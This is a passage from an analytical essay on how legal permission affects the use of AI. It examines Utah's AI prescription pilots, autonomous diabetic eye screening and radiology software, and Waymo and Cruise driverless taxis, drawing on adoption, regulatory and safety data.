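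The state replied a day later and refused to suspend the pilot. In its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), the Utah Department of Commerce pointed out that several medical professionals had vetted the plan before launch and that the board's role was advisory. It argued mainly that the pilot already met the standard of care because a licensed doctor reviewed every refill. That is a good defence of phase one, but it amounts to saying that the part of the waiver the board feared was not yet in use. For phases two and three, the state could offer only its plan to proceed in steps. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group, wrote in May to support the board's call for suspension.

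Critics also objected that the system doesn't routinely have access to patients' medical records. Surescripts shows that a patient filled a prescription, but it doesn't reliably show recent blood tests or a later diagnosis by another doctor. In its *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy conceded that this information matters most in chronic disease, which is what Doctronic's renewals are for.

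The office considered requiring Doctronic to obtain a patient's medical record or hold a free video visit before the system could renew a prescription. It instead recommended that Doctronic urge patients to provide the record or attend a visit, and record why they decline. A strict requirement would have shut out many people without a regular doctor, who by one estimate are about 22% of Utah's adults. The office also doubted that ordinary renewals were based on much better information. Doctors often approve refill requests from a queue without looking closely at each patient, and Utah's pharmacists may already supply an emergency refill of up to 30 days, or the last quantity dispensed, without the prescriber's authorisation.

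That comparison with ordinary practice is fair. The office's other argument, that the drug list already leaves out the medicines for which a full record matters most, is less convincing. In the same memo, the office mentions blood tests that are relevant to the safety of metformin and statins, which are both on the list. It also proposes that patients have current laboratory results on file before the system renews the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban, so for those drugs it was asking for part of the record that it had declined to require in general.

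The dispute changed the pilot. The office removed flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeat, and butalbital, an ingredient in a headache medicine, which would leave 190 of the original 192 entries. In the memo it had also proposed extra questions about bleeding for patients on blood thinners and a doctor's visit after about 90 days. It wanted Doctronic to delete a clause in its terms of service that said the company could not be liable for malpractice. A joint working group of the board and the office now reviews new proposals before the office approves them.

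### First-time prescriptions for acne

On 5 October 2026, Nolla Health began offering AI-generated acne prescriptions in Utah. Its app goes further than Doctronic's because it starts treatment. With no earlier prescription to confirm, the software also has to diagnose the problem. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026) reported that Nolla was the first company to meet the licensing board before the state approved its pilot, and a physician chosen by the board oversees the reviews.

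A patient photographs their face, fills in a medical questionnaire and receives a severity score for their acne. If the acne is mild or moderate, the software can choose among eight creams and gels. It must refuse or refer patients who are under 18, are pregnant or have severe acne, and it may not prescribe pills. The app costs about $5 a month and a custom-mixed medicine about $50 a month, compared with $150 to $300 for a typical visit to a dermatologist.

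For the first 100 patients, the state requires two doctors to approve each prescription in advance. Cybernews' *AI can now prescribe acne medication in Utah* also reports two, though HealthDay mentions one. For the next 400 patients, the software sends prescriptions itself and a doctor reviews them weekly. After that, doctors check at least 10% each month. To leave the first stage, Nolla has to show that the doctors agree with the software at least 95% of the time and that the software has never missed a hard stop, a rule that should have blocked a prescription. A severe adverse event returns the whole service to full review.

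On the same cases, Doctronic would fail the 95% threshold with 91% under one definition of agreement and pass it with 97% under another. The document Doctronic signed lists agreement with doctors as a benchmark but doesn't set a figure. Nolla says its software agreed with doctors in more than 96% of cases in internal tests, little more than the threshold requires, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Is Now Writing Prescriptions For Acne In This US State*.

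One hundred patients are also too few to establish the agreement rate that precisely. If each received one prescription and the software's true agreement rate were 91%, it would still reach 95 out of 100 by luck about one time in ten. In its published description of the threshold, the office refers to hundreds of cases, which would make such luck much rarer, but the first stage covers only 100 patients.

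In October the office also announced pilots with August AI, which would refill medicines for people with long-term conditions, and Expect Fitness, which would offer virtual pelvic floor therapy. Both companies need written approval before they can reduce human oversight. Legion Health has a refill pilot too. Cybernews reported plans for others at two large Utah health systems, University of Utah Health and Intermountain Health.

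The office chooses what to test largely by how much harm a wrong answer could do and how hard it would be to undo. This is why an AI is allowed to start someone on an acne cream but not to raise a dose of lisinopril. Whether legal barriers fall depends only partly on how good the models are. Some tasks may stay off limits for a long time because the rare mistake would be too harmful, even if a model makes fewer such mistakes than doctors do.

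### What still limits use in Utah

The waiver has allowed companies to build and sell services that Utah law would otherwise have blocked, and it has produced data on how often doctors agree with the services. As far as the published record shows, it has not yet let an AI renew prescriptions on its own. The agreement requires a licensed reviewer in place of the licensed prescriber required by statute, so the practical effect is much the same during phase one.

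Utah's most important legal barrier is still partly in place, so the state's experience is not yet good evidence against the prediction that use will rise once barriers fall. It does suggest that a legal constraint can be lifted only in part. Regulators who lift one are likely to replace it with conditions, which may take years to go away.

It is unclear why phase one has lasted so long. Too few patients may have asked for renewals in each group of drugs. The office may want to see better agreement, which would point to a model limitation, or it may be moving slowly because of the board's objections. The number of patients would help distinguish these explanations, but neither the state's updates nor the press reports include it. Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's other founder, has called repeat use "off the charts". That suggests the people who try the service like it, but there may still be very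 few of them.

Several other barriers would remain even once phase two began. One is organisational: the system has no link to medical records, so it must rely on what patients remember and choose to mention. Another is legal, because the waiver didn't address liability. Michelle Mello, a professor of health law at Stanford, told Marketplace for *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) that courts haven't settled whether the company behind the AI bears the responsibility that a signing doctor normally would. Doctronic carries malpractice insurance for its system, which protects it against some of that uncertainty. A doctor must still put their name to each prescription, and someone has to persuade doctors to do so for renewals they haven't read.

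The benefits are also uncertain. After three months, the office had heard favourable anecdotes about round-the-clock availability and support for several languages, but said it had no robust evidence of benefits because it had left most of those measurements for later phases. Patients whose own doctor renews a prescription after one phone call have little reason to switch, so demand may come mainly from people who lack a regular doctor or face a long wait. The service could help these people most, but it is also least likely to find their records.

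No other state appears to have let an AI renew prescriptions. Arizona, Texas and Wyoming have sandboxes or similar schemes that could allow it, and Doctronic has talked with officials in several states. Even rapid growth in AI renewals might not show up in Anthropic's usage records, because Doctronic's software may not run on Claude.

Utah's waiver of its permanent licensing law is temporary, whereas *Fortune*'s account suggested that the barriers to AI were temporary. Doctronic's first 12 months ended in late October 2026, and the service can continue only if the office grants an extension. The office may grant up to two one-year extensions. After that, the ordinary rule applies to Doctronic again unless the legislature or the licensing division has changed it.

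## Medical images, where some AI has been allowed to diagnose since 2018

In April 2018, the FDA authorised IDx-DR, software that looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina and gives a result that no specialist has to check. Its use offers a longer test of what happens once an AI may legally act alone than Utah's pilots, which are too new and still involve doctors too much to show this. Radiology, which covers X-rays and other scans, has far more authorised AI products, but most assist a doctor who still reads the image.

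Most of this software is not a language model, so its use is not counted in the red or blue area of the March chart. It can still show whether the use of AI rises after the law permits it.

### Eye screening without a specialist

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. More than 24,000 Americans lose some of their vision to this damage, called diabetic retinopathy, each year, although treatment works well if doctors find it early. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) reports that fewer than 50% of people with diabetes have eye exams as often as recommended. They usually have to make a separate appointment with an eye specialist, and many never do.

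With IDx-DR, patients can have the exam at their ordinary doctor's office. A staff member takes four photographs of the retinas, and one algorithm checks within seconds whether they are sharp and show the right area. If not, the staff member retakes them, sometimes after giving drops that widen the pupils. Another algorithm then looks for signs of disease, such as tiny haemorrhages, and combines them into a single result. Patients with more than mild disease go to a specialist, and the rest should have another exam in a year.

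The trial behind the authorisation enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no known retinopathy at ten primary care sites. Clinic staff operated the system after four hours of training. Expert photographers also took wider, three-dimensional images of the same eyes, and a specialist reading centre in Wisconsin graded them without the AI. Of the 819 patients with complete results, 198 had more than mild retinopathy, and IDx-DR detected 173 of them.

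After statistical adjustment, the system's sensitivity (the share of people with the disease whom it detects) was 87.2%, and its specificity (the share of people without the disease whom it clears) was 90.7%. Both beat the targets the researchers had discussed with the FDA, 85% and 82.5%, though the margin of error for sensitivity extended down to 81.8%. Among 1,000 patients like those in the trial, the system would correctly refer about 209, miss 31 and send 71 to a specialist unnecessarily. The researchers had deliberately recruited some people at higher risk, so an ordinary clinic would probably see more false alarms for each real case.

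An almost identical system had reached a sensitivity of 97% on a laboratory dataset. Abràmoff and his colleagues gave several reasons for the drop to 87%. Clinic staff took poorer photographs than professionals do, and the trial selected its patients less narrowly than laboratory studies tend to. The reading centre also examined more of each retina than the software did, so part of the drop reflects a stricter test rather than worse performance. Even 87% is higher than the sensitivity of eye doctors in three earlier studies, which was 33%, 34% and 73%, although those studies involved different patients.

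The authorisation covers only adults aged 22 and over without a previous diagnosis of retinopathy, and the system reports only on diabetic eye disease. In the trial it did not flag six of the 11 people who had an enlarged cup (the hollow at the centre of the optic disc), a possible sign of glaucoma. An eye doctor might have noticed the enlarged cups, so the software serves only one purpose of an eye exam.

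### Why few patients got the AI exam

Permission came well before the arrangements clinics normally rely on to offer a service. *A reimbursement framework for artificial intelligence in healthcare* describes some of the steps that followed. The American Diabetes Association first supported autonomous AI exams in its 2020 standards of care. The National Committee for Quality Assurance, which grades American health plans, changed its wording so that an AI exam would count towards a plan's score for eye care. A billing code for AI retinal screening took effect only in January 2021, almost three years after the authorisation.

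Use then stayed very low. *Study examines the use of AI–based detection of diabetic retinopathy* (Hutton, 2024) reported on a study of health records from 62 American healthcare organisations. From 2021 to 2023, 3,440 patients had an AI exam under the new code, or 0.09% of those with diabetes. The yearly rate was 58 exams per 100,000 patients with diabetes in 2021 and 58.6 in 2023.

Over the same two years, use of traditional remote screening rose by 185%. In remote screening, a clinic also photographs the retina, but a specialist elsewhere reads the image. Clinics that took it up had evidently found a camera, someone to operate it and time for the exam, so those needs can't fully explain why AI screening did not grow. The researchers pointed to cost, awareness, links with existing systems and the need for FDA approval to cover the clinic's particular camera. But remote screening was also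 rare, and a few large organisations could have produced most of its growth.

The records probably miss some AI exams, such as those that clinics did not bill under the code. More than 1,000 clinics have IDx-DR, now sold as LumineticsCore, according to its maker, cited in the review *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*. But a clinic with the system may use it only occasionally. KFF Health News described one group of clinics that did about 700 AI exams in a year, or roughly three per working day across the group. Nearly a quarter of the exams detected retinopathy.

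The fee for each exam does not look like the main obstacle. AEYE Health, which sells a rival system, put the average payment in 2025 at about $45 to $55 for an autonomous exam, compared with $17 or $18 for remote screening. But the higher fee also has to cover the AI software, along with cameras and staff time. At $50 an exam, that group of clinics would have earned about $35,000 a year from its 700 exams. A busy clinic can cover those costs more easily than one that sees a few diabetic patients a week.

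More recent insurance data show growth from a small base. *AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (Pajerowski, 2026) examined a national sample of claims for 21 groups of AI services, including eye screening, heart scans and liver imaging. The number of patients who received any of them rose from 6,300 in January 2024 to almost 17,000 in December 2025. About 1,000 clinicians a month billed for these services in late 2025, although more than 200,000 healthcare organisations had agreed prices for them with insurers. AI retinal screening was arguably the most widely contracted service. Many organisations could have billed for the exam and did not, though having an agreed price doesn't mean that an organisation owns the equipment.

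Low use is also hard to explain by a lack of benefit. *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth* (Wolf, Channa and colleagues, 2024) found in a randomised trial that the AI exam increased both screening and follow-up care among young people with diabetes. *Autonomous AI-assisted diabetic retinopathy screening at primary care* (Leong, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) studied 3,745 adults at Johns Hopkins whom either a doctor or the AI had referred to an eye clinic. Patients at risk were more likely to go if they had had the AI exam, though the two groups may have differed in other ways. Abràmoff, who led the original trial, co-wrote both papers, so independent confirmation would be valuable.

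The way the United States organises eye care probably matters more. Retinal Physician notes that the country has no central screening programme, whereas Scotland, which has one, adopted automated sorting of retinal images in 2011. A central programme can buy the software once and use it on every patient's photographs. In the United States, each practice has to choose a product, connect it to its records, train its staff and persuade patients to stay for another test. Widespread use therefore depends on thousands of separate decisions.

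### Radiology, where the doctor still reads the scan

In 2016, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI who later won a Nobel Prize, said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would soon outperform them. He has since conceded that his statement was too broad, according to the Croatian news article *Ova profesija trebala je među prvima 'nestati' zbog AI-a. Dogodilo se suprotno* (tportal). *This job has become the ultimate case study* (Eadicicco, 2026), a CNN article, reports that the Bureau of Labor Statistics now projects that American employment in radiology will grow 5% between 2024 and 2034, compared with 3% for all occupations.

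Employment of radiologists can grow even if AI has a large effect on their work. Natoe AI (2026), a company that sells AI-assisted scan reading, cites research that projects a shortage of radiologists until 2055. It reports that the number of scans grows by nearly 5% a year and the number of training places by 2%. Over ten years, scans would increase by about 63% and training places by 22%. AI could take over much of the reading in those conditions without putting any radiologist out of work, so the failure of Hinton's forecast about jobs is weak evidence about the gap between what AI can do and what people use it for.

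The number of authorised products is also a poor guide to use, because a product stays on the FDA's list even if no hospital uses it. IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026) counts 1,614 entries in the list of 4 September 2026. RT Medical's *FDA reveals the top 10 radiology AI vendors* gives 1,524 for the end of March. About 76% of the September entries, or some 1,230 products, are for radiology.

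For most of these products, a company gets clearance by showing that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) explains that the comparison covers intended use, technology and performance tests. Companies used this route for 1,376 of 1,430 devices, according to AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals*. It suits tools that do what earlier ones did, such as marking suspicious spots for a radiologist or moving urgent scans up the queue. Software that reported scans without a radiologist would at first have had no earlier device to be compared with. IDx-DR had none either, so its maker had to use a separate route for new kinds of device.

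FDA clearance lets a company sell a tool for a stated purpose, which in radiology is usually to help a doctor. It doesn't show that patients do better when doctors use the tool. AuntMinnie's *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes* reported that only three of 1,357 cleared AI devices had been tested for effects on outcomes such as deaths or hospital readmissions.

In April 2026, the FDA refused a request from Harrison.ai, which makes radiology software, to exempt some detection, diagnosis and triage products from review before sale. The agency cited variable performance, the risk of false results and the limits of monitoring products already in use, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices*. It also rejected the argument that clearance of one product should count as assurance for the company's next one. Carey's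 *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* reported that the FDA instead encouraged companies to use change control plans, which let them make agreed updates without a new application.

RSNA, the Radiological Society of North America, had opposed the exemption, arguing that developers had trained most imaging models only on past data and had tested few in prospective trials, which follow patients from the time the AI is used. Radiologists have an interest in keeping AI under review, but the ten-point drop in IDx-DR's sensitivity shows that results on past data may not carry over to a clinic.

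Language models have even less access to this market. As of June 2026, the FDA did not appear to have authorised any device based on generative AI, the kind that produces text or images. That month, the company Aidoc announced that the FDA had given breakthrough designation to software that drafts reports on chest X-rays (Imaging Technology News, *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports*, 2026). The designation is meant to speed up review but does not permit sale. The FDA has asked for comments on how it should assess and monitor such products.

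### Liability, payment and time

When software makes a diagnosis on its own, no doctor reads the image, so there is no doctor to hold responsible for a missed diagnosis. The maker of IDx-DR therefore accepts liability in its contracts, an arrangement that *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* calls exceptional. When software only assists, a radiologist still signs the report and is presumably responsible for it. Radiologists may have to explain why they ignored a correct warning or followed a wrong one. They have little reason to spend less time on an image when the software finds nothing.

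Payment follows a similar division. The American Medical Association's *CPT codes offer the language to report AI-enabled health services* describes "augmentative" AI as software whose analysis a doctor has to interpret. Insurers that cover such a service pay for the AI in addition to the doctor's work. Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for older people, paid only about a third of radiologists' claims for AI software services between 2018 and 2023, according to AuntMinnie's *Medicare pays about one-third of radiology SaaS AI claims*. Many other tools have no billing code, so a hospital has to recover their cost through faster work or better care.

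Reliable payment can greatly increase the use of AI. In 2018, Medicare began to pay for software that estimates blood flow in the heart's arteries from a CT scan. By 2022, its use among Medicare patients had grown 11-fold, although a small number of well-resourced hospitals accounted for much of it. Manatt's *AI-Enabled Care Is on the Rise for Medicare Beneficiaries* found a significant rise in AI services overall between 2018 and 2023. The comparison with eye screening suggests that a payment code helps most where specialists already have the scanner, the patients and a use for the result.

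A hospital may not recover the cost of an AI tool through faster reading. Curtis Langlotz, who directs a centre for AI in medical imaging at Stanford, said in Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology’s Efficiency Crisis?* (2026) that detection and triage tools can slow radiologists down, because radiologists have to work out which findings are false. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 X-rays show a fracture, and a tool catches 18 of them but also wrongly flags 5% of the rest. The radiologist still reads all 1,000 images and now has 49 false alarms to dismiss as well. Despite the extra work, the tool may still be worth having for the fractures the radiologist would otherwise have missed.

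Langlotz was giving an expert opinion, not the result of a time study. Other uses of AI do save time. Eadicicco reported that software can produce good MRI images from fewer measurements, which shortens each scan and lets a hospital see more patients. Radiologists also use AI to set priorities and summarise reports. They still make the diagnoses, write most of the reports and examine some patients in person.

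### Europe lets AI report some normal images alone

The time savings could be larger if nobody had to look at the images that AI classifies as normal. In 2022, Oxipit had European certification for ChestLink, which reports chest X-rays on its own if it finds no abnormality and sends the rest to a radiologist. The Verge Today noted that most chest X-rays in primary care are normal, so a cautious system could in theory spare radiologists much of the reading. It is unclear how many hospitals have let ChestLink report alone. Another company, behold.ai, said it had clearance in 2020 for similar software, but British regulators still required a radiologist to evaluate every decision.

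Breast screening followed in September 2026, when the Berlin company Vara received European certification for software that reports clearly normal mammograms by itself. European programmes usually have two people read every mammogram, although around 97% turn out normal, according to The Next Web's *Vara wins world’s first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone*. For 1,000 women, that means 2,000 readings. If the software could safely close 500 cases, radiologists would have 1,000 readings left, all of them of the harder images.

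Vara (2026) reports that more than half of Germany's organised breast screening programme already uses its software, for over 250,000 screenings a month. Most makers of AI for American clinics lack that advantage. The certification draws on PRAIM, a study of 460,000 women. PRAIM was not a randomised trial, so differences between the women or the clinics could account for some of its results. Vara acknowledges that few AI systems for breast screening have been tested in prospective studies, but says the best ones find more cancers than human readers alone without causing more false alarms.

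The certification does not by itself remove radiologists from the process. According to PharmaShots' *Vara Gains CE Certification for Autonomous Breast Cancer Screening AI*, use depends on national guidelines and on whether clinics are ready. A monitoring system tracks the AI and the mammography equipment, and returns all images to radiologists if readings go outside set limits. This safeguard is sensible because a cancer in an image that nobody looks at may go unnoticed until the woman has symptoms or attends her next screening. It also means a programme has to keep enough radiologists available to take the work back.

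### How much of the shortfall is due to the law

The law explains why American eye screening did not use AI before April 2018, but it explains very little of the low use since. The missing billing code probably delayed clinics until 2021, but it cannot explain why the number of AI exams stayed flat for the next two years while remote screening, which paid less in 2025, nearly tripled. Accuracy does not seem to be the main problem, though poor photographs take up staff time. Almost a quarter of patients in the trial needed eye drops, and 4% got no result. The remaining obstacles are mostly organisational, and include the cost of software for a clinic with few patients, the need to link it to cameras and records, and the absence of anyone in charge of screening as a whole.

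In radiology, the effects of the law are harder to separate from the limits of the models. American rules don't forbid autonomous diagnosis, as IDx-DR shows, but a company has to prove that its system is safe without a doctor, and few have run the trials that could prove it. A better model would help a company pass such a trial, but the company would still have to run one and find customers who could pay for the product. Even then, if software cleared the normal chest X-rays, radiologists would still have to read the abnormal ones and work with patients.

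Eye screening therefore supports the prediction that use rises after a legal barrier falls, but only if the prediction allows the rise to take many years. In Pajerowski's claims data, the number of patients who received AI services doubled about every 16 months. If eye screening grew at that pace from its 2023 rate, half of Americans with diabetes would have a yearly AI exam by about 2036. This estimate is rough because growth could slow as the keenest clinics finish adopting the exam, or speed up if large health systems adopt it all at once.

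## Driverless taxis, where permission and capability arrived separately

AI eye screening spread slowly in the United States partly because thousands of clinics had to choose it one by one. Driverless taxis largely avoid that problem. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, develops the driving system, puts it in its own cars and decides which cities to serve, so it doesn't have to wait for hospitals or employers to reorganise their work. The same system also runs under very different state laws, so if the cars don't run where the law permits them, something other than the law must be holding them back.

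### What the car must do alone

A driverless car has to work out where it is, recognise what is around it, predict what other road users will do and choose a safe path, many times a second. Waymo's cars use cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. Dnistran notes in *Waymo Pulls Its Robotaxis Off All U.S. Highways After California Ban* that the cars navigate in areas mapped in advance.

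With a person behind the wheel, such a system can fail now and then and still be useful, because the person takes over. Without one, the car itself must notice that something is wrong and stop safely. Nobody inside a driverless Waymo is driving, but the company's staff often help from a distance. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026), an analysis of data from a California regulator, counts 161,824 stops for remote help between July and September 2026, or about one every 200 miles.

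The models were limited mainly by rare situations, because human drivers so seldom have serious crashes. Waymo estimates that on the kinds of street where it operates, people have a crash that kills or seriously injures someone about once every 4.8 million miles. A system that had one every million miles would be almost five times as dangerous, yet it could drive further than most people do in a lifetime before anybody saw the fault. Such faults tend to appear in situations like a lane closed for roadworks or a police car slowing traffic. In November 2026, federal regulators were still investigating a software fix meant to stop Waymo's cars from passing stopped school buses.

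### Who has to give permission

States decide whether a car may drive on their roads without a human driver. Texas passed a law in 2017 that allowed it and stopped cities from making their own rules. Arizona's governor did much the same by executive order in March 2018. Texas now requires commercial driverless services to get state authorisation, but both states remain permissive.

California requires driverless taxi companies to get permits from two agencies. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether the cars may use the roads, and the Public Utilities Commission decides whether a company may carry paying passengers in them. Either agency can delay or restrict a service. In August 2026 the commission approved Waymo's expansion to a total of 18 counties, and in November the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways.

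New York state law requires a licensed driver to keep at least one hand on the wheel, as Newsmax's *New York Gov. Hochul Pulls Plug on Robotaxi Expansion* (2026) explains. A paid service in New York City would also need licences from the city's Taxi and Limousine Commission, so changing state law would not be enough there.

The federal government regulates the vehicle itself. Its safety standards were written for human drivers, so they require equipment such as mirrors and brake pedals. Waymo's Jaguars are production cars that still have this equipment, so they don't need an exemption. Zoox, which Amazon owns, builds a vehicle with no steering wheel or pedals. Reason's *The Trump administration just named a frontrunner in the robotaxi race* (2026) reported that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration gave Zoox the first exemption for commercial driverless service on 30 July 2026.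 The exemption lasts two years and covers up to 2,500 vehicles a year.

That cap is slightly above the minimum estimate of Waymo's combined fleet in San Francisco and Los Angeles, so it would hardly restrict a newcomer. It would be more restrictive for a company that wanted tens of thousands of purpose-built taxis. The agency also plans to drop requirements that make sense only for human drivers, which could eventually make some exemptions unnecessary.

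Congress could override state bans. The SELF DRIVE Act would stop states from prohibiting automated driving systems "in whole or in part" (FreightWaves, *Self-driving bill greenlights revenue-generating rigs*, 2026). A House panel advanced it by 12 votes to 11 in February 2026 (Fox News, *Congress moves to set national rules for self-driving cars, overriding states*). In May, another House committee voted 62 to 2 for a transport bill with federal rules for driverless trucks and other commercial vehicles. It remained unclear whether legislators would agree on a broader bill (Mondaq, *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework For Commercial Motor Vehicles*, 2026).

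### How long service took to follow permission

The table lists the date of permission and the date Waymo opened its driverless service to everyone. For the California cities, permission means the commission's approval of paid driverless rides. The fleet sizes are Bloomberg estimates from about 1 September 2026, as reported in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026).

| Place | Permission | Open to everyone | Waymo cars |
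|---|---|---|---|
| Austin | 2017 | March 2025 | over 300 |
| Phoenix | March 2018 | October 2020 | over 500 |
| San Francisco | August 2023 | June 2024 | over 1,200 |
| Los Angeles | March 2024 | November 2024 | over 900 |
| San Diego | August 2026 | gradually from September 2026 | just starting |
| New York City | none | no service | none in paid service |

The delay fell from more than seven years in Austin to a few weeks in San Diego. Texas law did not prevent Waymo from carrying passengers in 2018, so the long wait in Austin was probably mainly because the system wasn't ready, although Waymo also chose to concentrate on other cities first. By 2026 Waymo's system worked in many places, and the company was waiting for California to approve more of them.

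San Diego's delay of a few weeks exaggerates how quickly service can follow a change in the law, because it covers only the time between the regulator's approval and the first public rides. Waymo had time to prepare while the commission considered its application. The delay also excludes the time needed to build a large service, and Compton (2026), in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, reported that the company was letting riders in gradually.

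Scale took longer everywhere. Waymo provided 10,000 rides a week in May 2023 and 250,000 in April 2025, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*. *New York City has defeated Waymo* (Popa, 2026) reports that by June 2026 Waymo was providing more than 500,000 paid rides a week in ten American cities. Weekly rides doubled about every five months in the first period, but the next doubling took 14 months. In absolute terms growth sped up, from about 10,000 extra weekly rides each month to about 18,000. A company that grows by adding cars might well follow this pattern, though slowing demand could also produce it.

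Using more recent data from California, Hubbard reports 1,528,823 driverless rides there in September 2026, or about 357,000 a week, 50% more than a year earlier. California also has more than half of the cars in Bloomberg's estimates, though its permits are stricter than those in Texas or Arizona. A large market seems to matter more to Waymo than a permissive law once several places allow the service.

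### When states took permission back

Cruise, a driverless taxi company owned by General Motors, received approval for paid rides throughout San Francisco on the same day as Waymo in August 2023, but lost it less than three months later. On 2 October, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car braked but struck her, stopped, and then tried to pull over while she was underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. Pulling over is sensible after most collisions, but in this rare case it made her injuries worse.

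California's DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits later that month. It judged the cars unsafe and said the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise then halted driverless service everywhere, including in Arizona and Texas, which had not withdrawn permission. It later put cars back on the road with safety drivers, but in December 2024 General Motors stopped funding the taxi business. GM cited the time and money needed to expand in a competitive market, and moved the remaining work into driver assistance for its own cars.

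The suspension began Cruise's decline, but lifting it might not have saved the company. Cruise had also lost public trust, and its owner no longer wanted to pay for the years of work ahead. Fox News' *New York halts robotaxi expansion plan* reported that regulators tightened oversight after the crash, and that having no similar incident helped Waymo expand in states such as Arizona and Texas.

Waymo later lost part of its own permission. It began public freeway rides in November 2025, after more than a decade of testing, according to Mint's *Waymo pauses robotaxi rides on freeways after California bars its driverless vehicles*. In May 2026 it stopped the freeway rides because cars had entered construction zones, and in June it recalled 3,871 vehicles. Freeway rides resumed at the end of July. On 5 November, three Waymo cars drove into another closed construction zone, near San Francisco.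 The next day, a Waymo car tried to pass police vehicles that were slowing traffic.

California's DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November. Kelety (2026) reported in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* that the ban will last until Waymo shows that it has corrected the problem. Potter (2026) added in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the system must reliably handle construction zones and emergency vehicles. This legal constraint exists because of a limitation in the model, and the model must improve before the constraint is lifted.

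Waymo also stopped freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where California's order doesn't apply, so repealing the ban would not necessarily bring the rides back. The earlier freeway pause gives a rough idea of how much such a limit reduces ridership. Waymo's rides in California fell from a peak of 330,400 a week in April to about 288,000 in July and August, then rose to 357,000 in September as freeway access returned. Hubbard links the dip to the pause, though weaker summer demand may have contributed.

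### How the cars compare with human drivers

The best independent comparison comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by insurers. It counted crashes serious enough to be reportable to the police, regardless of fault. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, Waymo's cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. Collision Repair Mag reported that human drivers in the same places had 900,509 in about 222 billion miles. That is one crash every 780,000 miles for Waymo and one every 247,000 for people, so Waymo's rate was 68% lower.

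The result varied a lot between cities. Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and only 35% lower in San Francisco. It was 4% higher in Austin, but Waymo had driven only about 555,000 miles there, too few for a reliable estimate. The paper *Rise of the machines* found that Waymo's cars hit another vehicle from behind 91% less often than human drivers did. Other vehicles hit them from behind 40% less often, which is evidence against the suspicion that cautious driverless cars merely cause other people to crash.

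The main objection is to how the researchers decided which crashes were reportable. Waymo has to report even trivial contact to the federal government, while the human figures come from police records. The researchers therefore read the companies' descriptions of each incident and judged whether it would have belonged in those records. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggested that inconsistencies in this measure might explain the weaker result in San Francisco. The descriptions can also be incomplete. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) used a language model to make similar judgements about incidents from all driverless operators. The model classed 7.5% of injury crashes as not reportable because the description never mentioned the injury.

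Missed crashes of this kind would make driverless cars look safer than they are, but people also fail to report many crashes to the police, which makes human drivers look safer too. Insurance claims avoid both problems. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a study of 25.3 million Waymo miles that found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than among human drivers. Waymo collaborated on the study with the reinsurer Swiss Re, so it is less independent than the IIHS study.

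Waymo's own figures cover far more driving, 271.3 million miles up to June 2026. Waymo estimates that its cars had 82% fewer crashes with any injury, and 95% fewer with a serious injury or death, than human drivers would have had over the same distance. The largest difference was at intersections, where Waymo had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles instead of an expected 404. For rear-end crashes, the count was 88 instead of 169.

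Another reason for caution about injury figures is Jang's finding that about half of driverless crashes involved a car with nobody inside to be hurt. In the crashes he compared, someone was injured in 28% of those involving a driverless car and 66% of those involving a human-driven one. When the driverless car had passengers, the figure was 44%, still well below that for human-driven cars. Empty cars thus explained about 42% of the difference between 28% and 66%.

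The overall advantage on city streets is too large for these objections to explain away, though its exact size is uncertain. The evidence on deaths is much weaker, because little more than one occurs per 100 million miles driven on American roads. Neither IIHS nor Waymo included freeways in the comparison, so a good record on city streets doesn't contradict California's judgement that the same cars were an "imminent hazard" on freeways.

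### Why most places still have no service

New York City is the clearest case of the law keeping out a system that works elsewhere. The city let Waymo test up to eight cars with trained drivers under a permit that ran until 31 March 2026, according to amNewYork's *Hochul’s self-driving for-hire AV pilot program draws anxiety from NYC groups, pols* (2026). In January, Governor Kathy Hochul proposed allowing driverless services elsewhere in the state, but she withdrew the plan in February for lack of support in the legislature. Waymo spent $1.1 million lobbying state officials in the first half of the year, according to Jefferson's *Uber and Waymo Have Spent More Than $15M This Year* (2026).

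Taxi drivers' groups opposed the plan largely because it threatened jobs. Popa calls the obstacles in New York "structural, not temporary", the opposite of what *Fortune* wrote about barriers to AI in general. That may be too strong, since the governor's proposal shows that some politicians are willing to change the law. But a safer system would not address the objection about jobs, and might strengthen it by making drivers more likely to be replaced.

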